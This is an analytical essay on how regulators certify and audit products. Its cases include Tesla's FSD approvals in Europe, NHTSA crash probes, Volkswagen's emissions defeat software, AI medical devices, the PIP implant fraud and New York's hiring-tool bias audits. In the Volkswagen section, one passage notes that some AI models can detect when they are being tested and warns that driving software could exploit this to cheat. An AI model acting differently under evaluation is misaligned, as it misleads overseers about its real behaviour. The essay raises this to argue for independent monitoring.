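| 157 | Automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways | The system in a type of vehicle |
| 155 | Cybersecurity | The maker's management system, then the vehicle type |
| 156 | Software updates | The maker's management system, then the vehicle type |

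Under Regulation 157, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. The rule applied to speeds of up to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and the forum later raised the limit to 130 km/h. It defines safety unusually precisely. If another car cuts in, the system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The regulation models this driver as taking 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A laboratory can therefore test whether a system meets the requirement, which it cannot do for the "appropriate" accuracy required by the AI Act.

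Regulations 155 and 156 combine certification with audit. Before approving a vehicle, the authority audits how the manufacturer handles cybersecurity and software updates, and issues a certificate for each that lasts at most three years. A manufacturer without these certificates can't get its vehicle approved. Manufacturers must also report at least once a year on the attacks they have detected. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have had to meet both rules.

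A software update can leave a car no longer matching its approval, just as the patched relay no longer matches its certificate. The update rule therefore requires the carmaker to work out, before sending out an update, whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must first extend the approval. In the United States, Tesla can change overnight how two million cars drive without a regulator's prior approval.

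None of these rules covers a car that drives itself through a city with nobody watching the road. The EU has had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but it limits how many of each type a maker can sell. A UN working party finished a draft global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to WP.29 for a vote scheduled for June. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027.

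Under the draft, a maker would need an audited safety management system and an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The maker would also have to monitor its cars on the road and report problems. The drafters wrote the same technical requirements in two legal forms, one for countries with type approval and one for countries where makers certify their own cars.

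### What the Netherlands approved

The Dutch authority, RDW, approved the system as an exception because, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, it doesn't fully meet Regulation 171. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority accept new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require. Such an approval is valid only in the country that grants it until the EU as a whole agrees, though other countries may recognise it in the meantime.

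The approval treats the system as driver assistance. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free. The car warns inattentive drivers and temporarily blocks the system if they keep ignoring the road.

About a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's system. Others wanted to examine it themselves. As of June, for example, the Finnish authority Traficom had discussed the approval with Tesla and RDW but was still undecided (Traficom, 2026). France and Germany objected to parts of the system, and Tesla changed it.

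The most surprising of these parts was a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a city street with a limit of 50 km/h. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cut to 10% in November. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Anyone could find the setting in the car's menu, so it did not take long testing to discover. RDW had approved the system with the 50% margin in place, and it took pressure from other governments to change it.

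National governments are due to vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France, which had been among the loudest critics, now plans to vote in favour. Germany's transport minister had already backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026). If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

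The vote would also affect other carmakers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that if member states authorise the system, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to it. ETSC objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors will in effect set policy on hands-off driving, and that outsiders have no formal way to comment. The complaint seems fair, because the decision concerns what every driver in Europe may do. Secrecy may suit a narrower decision, such as approving one company's brake design.

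### How good was the evidence?

RDW tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, with more than 1,000 test runs, some in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

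This is far more than a provider of a CV-ranking tool will have to show anyone, and it's better than comparing Teslas with old cars of other makes. But if trained testers drove the test cars and ordinary owners drove the others, part of any difference in safety came from the drivers.

RDW also monitors the system after approval, and Tesla reports to it monthly instead of yearly. By about mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars equipped with the system had driven 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say how much of that distance was driven with the system switched on.

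Even taken at face value, the figure is weak evidence about deaths. The Netherlands has very roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres driven. At that rate, ordinary cars would average about 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres and would have a nearly 90% chance of having none. By the zero-failure rule for laboratory tests, RDW would need about 600 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that the system is no deadlier than average. Minor crashes are much more common and could reveal problems sooner, but RDW has published no count of them.

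In April, RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, its wording was "at least as safe as". The second claim is easier to defend and close to the legal test in Article 39, but both rest on data that RDW says it can't fully publish because they are commercially sensitive. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. ETSC replies in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports RDW's claim, and that independent research hasn't found that this kind of assistance adds safety beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires.

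A Reuters review found that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish authorities safety figures that researchers considered misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). According to a Chinese account of the review, 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), Tesla told Sweden that cars using FSD went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag, while the American average included minor bumps. It also compared its new cars with a much older national fleet.

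The first of these errors alone could have a large effect. If, hypothetically, one crash in four set off an airbag, an average car would look four times as safe as average. RDW told Reuters that it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, and there is no sign that the Dutch approval depended on these numbers. But some regulators had less of their own data to check them against.

Another weakness of type approval is the maker's power over the authority that examines its vehicles. In *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, Lambert (2026) reports that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. RDW could refuse these requests, but a maker unhappy with one authority can take its next model to another.

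### What American regulators found

American regulators have learned about the system mostly from crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes in which a driver assistance system was on within the previous 30 seconds. It also collects complaints from drivers. When it sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis and then a request for a recall. Makers usually agree to recall the cars before NHTSA issues an order.

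| Date | Action | Teslas covered | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Recall | about 54,000 | FSD could roll through stop signs |
| February 2023 | Recall | about 363,000 | FSD could break traffic rules, especially at junctions |
| December 2023 | Recall | about 2 million | Autopilot, an older system, did too little to keep drivers attentive |
| October 2024 | Investigation | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | FSD might not notice when its cameras can't see well |
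| October 2025 | Investigation | 2.9 million | Running red lights and driving on the wrong side |

In all three recalls, Tesla's remedy was a software update. The largest recall came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In April 2024 it opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

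The investigation into poor visibility has been slow too. In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in Arizona in low sun. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, in June 2024, and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras' visibility is poor. NHTSA opened its investigation that October and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, 28 months after the crash. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes the upgrade as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

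By then the agency had identified nine crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla also described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. A regulator that waits for crash reports therefore depends on the manufacturer to identify the crashes.

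NHTSA opened the other investigation with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). According to Carrier Management (2025), it began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. A test before sale could catch this sort of fault, at least if it happens often. If the car runs a red light once in 10,000 junctions, RDW's 1,000 test runs would probably miss it unless each included many junctions.

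A report that a driving system was on shortly before a fatal crash doesn't show that the system caused it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more such crashes in federal records in November, but redactions make it hard for the public to learn what happened. In July, crash investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden FSD, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Europe has no equivalent body for road crashes, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

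RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the American crashes and Tesla's American safety record are both poor evidence of how safe the European version is, even though the large majority of the distance driven with FSD was in North America.

### How Volkswagen passed

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-known failure of advance approval for cars. Volkswagen's diesels passed in both Europe and the United States. The usual contrast between European advance approval and American self-certification doesn't apply to emissions, because the United States also certifies those in advance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue a certificate for each group of engines every model year before the maker can sell the cars, though the maker runs most of the tests itself.

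Both tests took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published pattern of speeds in a car on rollers while instruments measured the exhaust. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel position, the speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure. A car that follows the test pattern while its steering wheel stays still is almost certainly on rollers. When the software detected the test, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

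Measurements in traffic exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

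California's air regulator and the EPA asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California retested them and found they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat, and about 11 million cars worldwide had it. The power to refuse a certificate therefore mattered a great deal, but only once someone had evidence from outside the laboratory.

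European authorities had less excuse than the Americans. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre published measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. European rules also banned software that defeats emission controls, but they allowed an exception for protecting the engine, which manufacturers interpreted broadly. No authority looked for such software, perhaps partly because manufacturers could go to a different authority for approval.

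The EU changed its rules afterwards. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. The vehicle approval law that took effect in 2020, which also contains Article 39, requires each country to check at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 newly registered. With about 10.6 million new cars a year, that is a minimum of roughly 265 checks a year across the EU. The Commission can also test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

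The lesson also applies to driving software, which has many more ways to recognise a test than an engine controller did. Some AI models can already detect when someone is testing them. RDW's use of public roads makes cheating harder, and nothing suggests that Tesla tried it. But an authority that tests a few cars, with the maker's knowledge, can't rule out cheating from those tests alone. It also needs data from ordinary owners' cars, collected in a way the maker doesn't control.

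### Delay against harm

Drivers in North America had general access to FSD for 41 months before Dutch drivers did. Whether Europe's delay was worthwhile depends on whether the system makes driving safer. Suppose Europeans would have driven a billion kilometres a year with it, on roads with five deaths per billion kilometres. If the system changed the death rate by a fifth, it would have prevented or caused about three deaths over the 41 months. Nobody has good enough data to say whether it makes driving safer or more dangerous.

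There are still reasons to lean towards caution. The pedestrian in Arizona never agreed to join a trial of driving software. A recall can't undo a death, and the American record suggests that recalls can take years even when the repair is only a download. But Europe has also benefited from the American approach. ETSC's letter to ministers relies on the two open American investigations, which exist because millions of Americans were already using the system.

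Canada's road death rate suggests that the way a country approves cars explains very little of the gap between the EU and the United States. Road deaths in 2023 and 2024 ran at about 45 per million people in the EU and well over 110 in the United States. Canada had only about 50, even though makers certify their own cars there, as they do in the United States. Americans also drive more, speed limits and enforcement differ, and large pickup trucks are dangerous to pedestrians.

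Comparisons of cars with the system on and off have similar problems. Drivers may switch it on mainly where driving is easy. They also take over when something looks wrong. If they then crash, the record may not count the crash against the system, and if they avoid a crash, the record credits the system with a safe trip.

Because the feature is only software, a fair test would be fairly easy to arrange. A regulator could ask Tesla to switch it on for a random half of the owners who want it and make the others wait. It would then compare all the crashes in the two groups, whoever was driving at the time. Suppose the waiting group has one airbag crash per million kilometres and the system cuts that by 20%. By the same method as for the grid audits, each group would need about

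(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353 million kilometres

That would take nearly three years at the Dutch fleet's pace in its first ten weeks or so. A fleet ten times as large could do it in under four months, and EU-wide approval might well produce a fleet of that size.

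## Medical devices and the audit that five countries share

Europe approves car designs in advance, while American carmakers certify their own. The roles are nearly reversed for medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, reviews nearly all high-risk devices and many moderate-risk ones before anyone can sell them. In the EU, the reviewer is usually a notified body, typically a private company that the maker chooses and pays.

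Suppose a company has developed software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. If it detects a possible bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list, but the radiologist still reads every scan.

### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA exempts many low-risk devices, such as bandages, from review. Other makers take one of three routes.

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the FDA decides |
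|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | Whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one |
| De Novo | Nothing similar exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Whether the device is reasonably safe and effective, and which rules later devices of its kind must meet |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high, as with a heart valve | Whether scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, shows that this device is reasonably safe and effective |

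The FDA created the category for tools like the scan reader in February 2018, when it authorised ContaCT through the De Novo route. ContaCT looks for blocked arteries in the brain scans of possible stroke patients and alerts a specialist. Its maker, Viz.ai, had tested it on 300 scans that two specialists also read, and it caught about 88% of the blockages. Other companies could then name ContaCT as their "predicate", the older device they compare their own with.

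The company can therefore take the scan reader through the 510(k) route, with an existing tool for detecting bleeds as the predicate. It sends the FDA a description of the software and its results on scans left out of the training data. The FDA doesn't normally inspect the company before clearing a device this way.

The obvious weakness of 510(k) is that it compares one product with another. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the process wasn't designed to show that devices are safe and effective. Small differences can also add up. If each new tool may catch two percentage points fewer bleeds than its predicate, the detection rate could fall from 90% to 80% after five new tools. For this kind of software the FDA also requires specific performance tests, which should prevent a drop that large.

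Even a good test result is a poor guide to how often an alert will be right at a particular hospital, because that also depends on how many of the hospital's scans show bleeding. Suppose the tool catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. If 5% of a hospital's scans show bleeding, out of 1,000 scans the tool flags 45 real bleeds and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alerts are right. At a hospital where only 1% of scans show bleeding, about 8% are right. The FDA cleared the same software for both hospitals, but staff at the second may well learn to ignore its alerts.

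The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them uses generative AI. About 76% are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Well over nine in ten were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA warns that the list isn't exhaustive, and a product that gets a second clearance is counted twice. The EU publishes no comparable count, though manufacturers have had to use its device database, Eudamed, since May 2026.

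### The same tool in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Makers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and it is class III if a wrong decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm.

An undetected brain bleed can kill, and official guidance gives software that diagnoses acute stroke to guide treatment as an example of class III. The company could argue that its tool only reorders a list and so belongs in class IIb. In class III, the notified body examines the technical documentation of that particular device. In class IIb, it examines the documentation of a representative device from each group of similar products, so if the company sells several such tools, the notified body might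 never examine the scan reader's file.

In either class, the notified body also audits the company's quality system. It then issues certificates that last up to five years and returns at least once a year for surveillance. Unlike an American 510(k), then, the European procedure includes an audit of the company before sale.

Device makers pay for review in both the United States and the EU. But Congress lets the FDA charge fees under a fixed schedule, and a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't apply to another US regulator. In the EU, it could choose among 51 notified bodies for medical devices at the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). EU rules limit shopping around somewhat, because a maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose any earlier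 refusal.

European makers complain more about delay than about strictness, and many have waited over a year for a certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times for certification under contracts signed from 25 February 2027. The notified body will have 30 days to process an application, 120 for the quality audit and 20 to issue the certificate. The documentation review usually runs alongside the audit, so the total is 170 days, but the notified body may pause the count several times while it waits for the maker to answer questions. The FDA's target for a 510(k) is 90 days, also with pauses.

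### When the model changes

An American maker needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes its purpose. The maker decides whether a change qualifies and, if it decides not, keeps a written justification. Retraining the scan reader on 50,000 more scans could easily qualify, and a company that retrains every month can't wait for FDA clearance each time.

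In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve such changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. The scan reader's plan might allow retraining on new scans from the same types of scanner. The company would test each new version on 150 unseen scans with bleeding and release it only if it caught at least 90% of them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it approves both, the company doesn't need to ask again before releasing a version that passes. The company can't use the plan to make the tool look for tumours.

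A plan like this one can approve a version that falls short of the 90% threshold. A retrained version that really catches only 87% of bleeds would still catch at least 135 of the 150, and so pass, about one time in six. If the company trained 12 such versions in a year and tested each on fresh scans, there would be a nearly 90% chance that at least one passed. With 1,500 scans instead of 150, a single such version would pass less than once in a thousand tries. The numbers of test scans and permitted attempts therefore matter at least as much as the threshold.

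Congress also guarded against standards slipping as each new device is compared with an earlier one. A competitor can use as its predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker later changed under its plan. As under the AI Act, inspecting the maker's records is the only way to find out whether it followed the plan.

The EU's device law does not yet provide for such plans. If the scan reader is in class III, the company must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect safety or performance, and wait for approval. Under the new time limits, the notified body will have 30 days to review the change, 90 more if it needs a further assessment, and 20 to amend the certificate. A company that retrains monthly could have four more versions ready before it gets permission to release the first.

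Devices approved under the law in force before May 2021 may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if the maker doesn't significantly change their design or purpose. Official guidance counts a major change to an algorithm as significant, but not a bug fix or security patch. This gives the makers of older AI tools a reason not to improve them, as does the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market.

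The European Commission wants to adopt the American idea. Its December 2025 proposal would distinguish between changes a manufacturer can make freely, changes it must report and changes that need approval, and would let a notified body and a manufacturer agree on a change control plan. This seems a clear improvement for AI. The main worry is that the notified body would be negotiating test thresholds with its own client.

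### Device law and the AI Act

The scan reader is also a high-risk system under the AI Act, because device law requires a notified body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only devices whose makers may certify themselves, such as some in class I, can fall outside the high-risk category. The narrower definition of a safety component that the EU adopted in July 2026 doesn't exempt the company's software, because the software is the regulated product itself rather than a component of one.

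From August 2028, the notified body will check compliance with the AI Act as part of the device assessment. The two laws overlap a good deal. Device law already covers risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, while the AI Act is more specific about training data, bias, logs and human oversight. If the company planned a retraining step in its original file, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment, but the notified body may still have to approve the step under device law.

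In 2026, device makers tried unsuccessfully to avoid having both the AI Act and device law apply to them directly. The European Parliament voted in March to remove devices from the products to which the AI Act applies directly, but the final deal in May removed machinery and kept devices. The trade association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had wanted the AI requirements to apply to its members only through device law.

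They did get a smaller concession. The amended AI Act lets the Commission limit specific duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For example, the Commission might decide that the risk management already required for devices is enough. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it until 2 August 2027 to adopt the measures. The extent of the remaining overlap will be unclear until the Commission acts.

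The larger question is also still open, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the same change that the May deal rejected. Agence Europe reported that several member states like the idea of a single set of rules for devices with AI. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that make it meaningful. Whether that is right depends on how fully and how soon the EU writes matching duties into device law, and the Commission would struggle to call the change a simplification if it left a gap of several years.

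The Commission also wants to put some software in lower risk classes, a part of the same proposal that has had less attention but could matter more. Any tool that fell into class I and no longer needed a notified body would normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act, even if the Act itself stayed the same.

### One audit for five regulators

A company that sells the scan reader worldwide used to face a separate inspection of its quality system by each country's regulator. Since 2017, it can instead have one audit under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. These countries piloted the programme from 2014 to 2016, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

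The company hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. Many of these firms, such as BSI and TÜV SÜD, are also notified bodies in Europe. The audits follow a three-year cycle, with a full audit at the start, a smaller one in each of the next two years and then a renewal. At a software company's office, the auditors look at how managers run the quality system, how developers test and release new versions, how the company chooses suppliers such as cloud providers, and how it handles complaints.

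The shared audit is based on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems at device makers, and on each country's own rules. For example, if a patient dies and the scan reader may have contributed, the company has 10 days to report the death to Canada and 30 days to report it to the United States. The auditor can pick one complaint from the files and check whether the company met both deadlines.

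The auditors grade each failure from 1 to 5. A failure in a process that directly affects the product, such as releasing a version without testing it, starts at 3. The grade rises by one if previous audits found the same problem, and by another one if a faulty product reached customers. The auditing organisation must alert the regulators within five working days if it gives any grade 5 or more than two grade 4s. The grades are more informative than a pass or fail, and regulators in all five countries can read them the same way.

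Sharing an audit doesn't mean sharing a decision. Each regulator still decides for itself which devices people may sell in its country.

| Country | How the regulator uses the audit | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | As evidence when a maker applies to sell a device | Entry in the national register |
| Brazil | To support the factory certificate that higher-risk devices need | Registration of the device |
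| Canada | As a condition for a licence in every class but the lowest | The licence |
| Japan | In audits before and after a device goes on sale | Oversight of approvals |
| United States | In place of routine inspections | All three review routes, and inspections prompted by a suspected problem |

The auditing firm BSI explains that the FDA also still conducts its own inspections for premarket approval and its own follow-up visits to companies that broke the rules. If hospitals reported that the scan reader was missing bleeds, the FDA could send its own inspectors the next week, regardless of what the last shared audit had found.

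Only Canada made the programme compulsory. Since January 2019, a company has needed an MDSAP certificate to get or keep a Canadian licence for any device above the lowest risk class. Elsewhere a maker can choose ordinary inspections instead. Canada is a fairly small market, so for a maker that sells little there, the cost of yearly audits may exceed the profit. Canada's rule combines audit and certification, because a company can't sell the device until someone has audited its conduct.

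The EU is only an observer in MDSAP. It can make suggestions, but the five members make the final decisions, according to slides from the Pharma Reg Afri Summit (2026). European guidance allows a notified body to consider an MDSAP report when planning its own surveillance audits, but the report can't replace them. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would promote closer cooperation with the programme without making the EU a member.

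A single shared audit can miss faults that separate inspections would catch. Suppose an inspector has a 30% chance of noticing a well-hidden fault. Five independent inspections would find it 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, of the time. The shared audit would have to be far more thorough to match that. Repeating it yearly adds less than independent inspections would, because the same firm with the same checklist may miss the same fault each time. In practice, few makers had five careful inspections, so most probably get more scrutiny now. But the pilot was designed to show that the programme was workable, so it doesn't establish that the programme makes devices safer.

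### The FDA adopts the international standard

The FDA's own quality rules resembled ISO 13485 but used different terms and required different records. On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of them with ISO 13485, plus a few American additions. The scan reader's maker can now run one quality system for the EU, the United States and the other MDSAP countries.

The FDA doesn't accept an ISO 13485 certificate as proof of compliance, and holding one doesn't exempt a company from inspection. FDA inspectors can also now read a company's internal audits, its audits of suppliers and the minutes of its management reviews of quality, which the old rules generally kept from them. These are probably the most useful records for an inspector, since they describe problems the company has already found. But the old rules protected them to encourage honesty, and some companies may now write less candid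 reports.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, had a certified quality system when it committed one of the largest medical device frauds in history. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited the company since 1997. The approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but from about 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that was not approved for use in the body.

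TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. Before they arrived, staff hid the industrial silicone and the papers that mentioned it. The auditors saw proper procedures and tidy records, and they renewed the company's certificates.

Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found them two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, but found no sign that the gel was toxic. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

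Few American women were affected. An FDA inspector had visited the same factory in May 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and the agency then sent a warning letter listing at least 11 failures in how PIP made them. That visit concerned a different product and came before PIP switched to industrial silicone, so it doesn't show that the FDA would have caught the fraud. It does suggest that a government inspector with no commercial tie to PIP was harder to satisfy.

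A fairly simple comparison of PIP's gel purchases with its implant production would probably have exposed the company, even without a surprise visit. For example, a hypothetical factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, something else is going into the implants. Financial auditors routinely make comparisons like this. PIP's auditors were checking whether the company had a procedure for buying materials, not what it bought.

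### What the courts decided

PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt asked for €40,000 after having her implants removed. She argued that the auditors should have looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required.

In February 2017 the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that the system existed partly to protect patients, and left it to national law whether they could claim damages.

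Schmitt lost her case that June because she hadn't shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In France, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay compensation, an appeal court disagreed, and the country's highest court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always said it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

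The Court's reading of the law as it stood seems right, but that law required little of auditors. An auditor who never looked at invoices or products would rarely come across evidence that something was wrong. The stronger duty would therefore rarely apply, leaving that auditor at less legal risk than one who checked more closely.

### Surprise visits, and a plan for fewer of them

The EU had begun to change its rules before the Court's judgment. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit makers unannounced at least once every three years. It also tightened the checks on notified bodies, and some of them stopped certifying devices.

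The Medical Device Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory in 2021, but it requires only one every five years. During or alongside the audit, the notified body must test samples of the product to check that they match the approved documentation. It can also make unannounced visits to suppliers. A lead auditor should not normally lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which makes it harder for the two to become too familiar. PIP used industrial silicone for about nine years, so under these rules it would have faced at least one unannounced audit in that time.

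The European Commission now wants to limit unannounced audits to cases where the notified body has a specific reason. Its proposal would also allow remote audits in place of visits, reduce surveillance to once every two years for makers with no safety problems, and replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. It decided a formal impact assessment wasn't necessary. Of the 427 responses to its consultation, 199 came from companies and one from a consumer organisation.

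There are good reasons to cut costs. Small firms make up about 90% of the industry, and the Commission's evaluation found that some niche devices have become harder to get, which also harms patients. Surprise visits to companies with clean records usually find nothing. But the Commission would drop the visits that don't depend on prior suspicion, and PIP's record looked clean to its notified body for years. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

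A surprise check of software can take very little work, because the auditor doesn't have to cut anything open, as with an implant. An auditor could go to a hospital, compute a digital fingerprint of the scan reader installed there and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. If even one character of the code differs, the fingerprints won't match. The company doesn't need to know which hospital the auditor has picked. This method fails if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company then controls what the auditor sees. In that case, the auditor could choose a time to send a fixed set of test scans through an ordinary hospital account and compare the answers with those in the approved file.

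## Legally required audits of hiring tools and online platforms

Under two newer audit laws, one in New York City and one in the EU, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the French implant maker PIP did with the notified body that missed its fraud. New York's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search, to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act.

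| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers and agencies that use certain tools to hire or promote in the city | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What the auditor examines | How often the tool favours each sex and racial group | Compliance with the Act's duties, from handling complaints to managing risks to society |
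| Who picks and pays the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| What the public sees | A table of results | The audit report, with redactions, and the platform's response |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing under this law | The platform must respond within a month, and the Commission may investigate |

### How New York measures bias

Suppose an employer in New York buys the CV-ranking tool that its maker assessed alone under the EU AI Act. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) places duties on the employer, not the maker. The employer must make sure that the tool has had a bias audit, defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool.

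The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

The auditor makes this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios.

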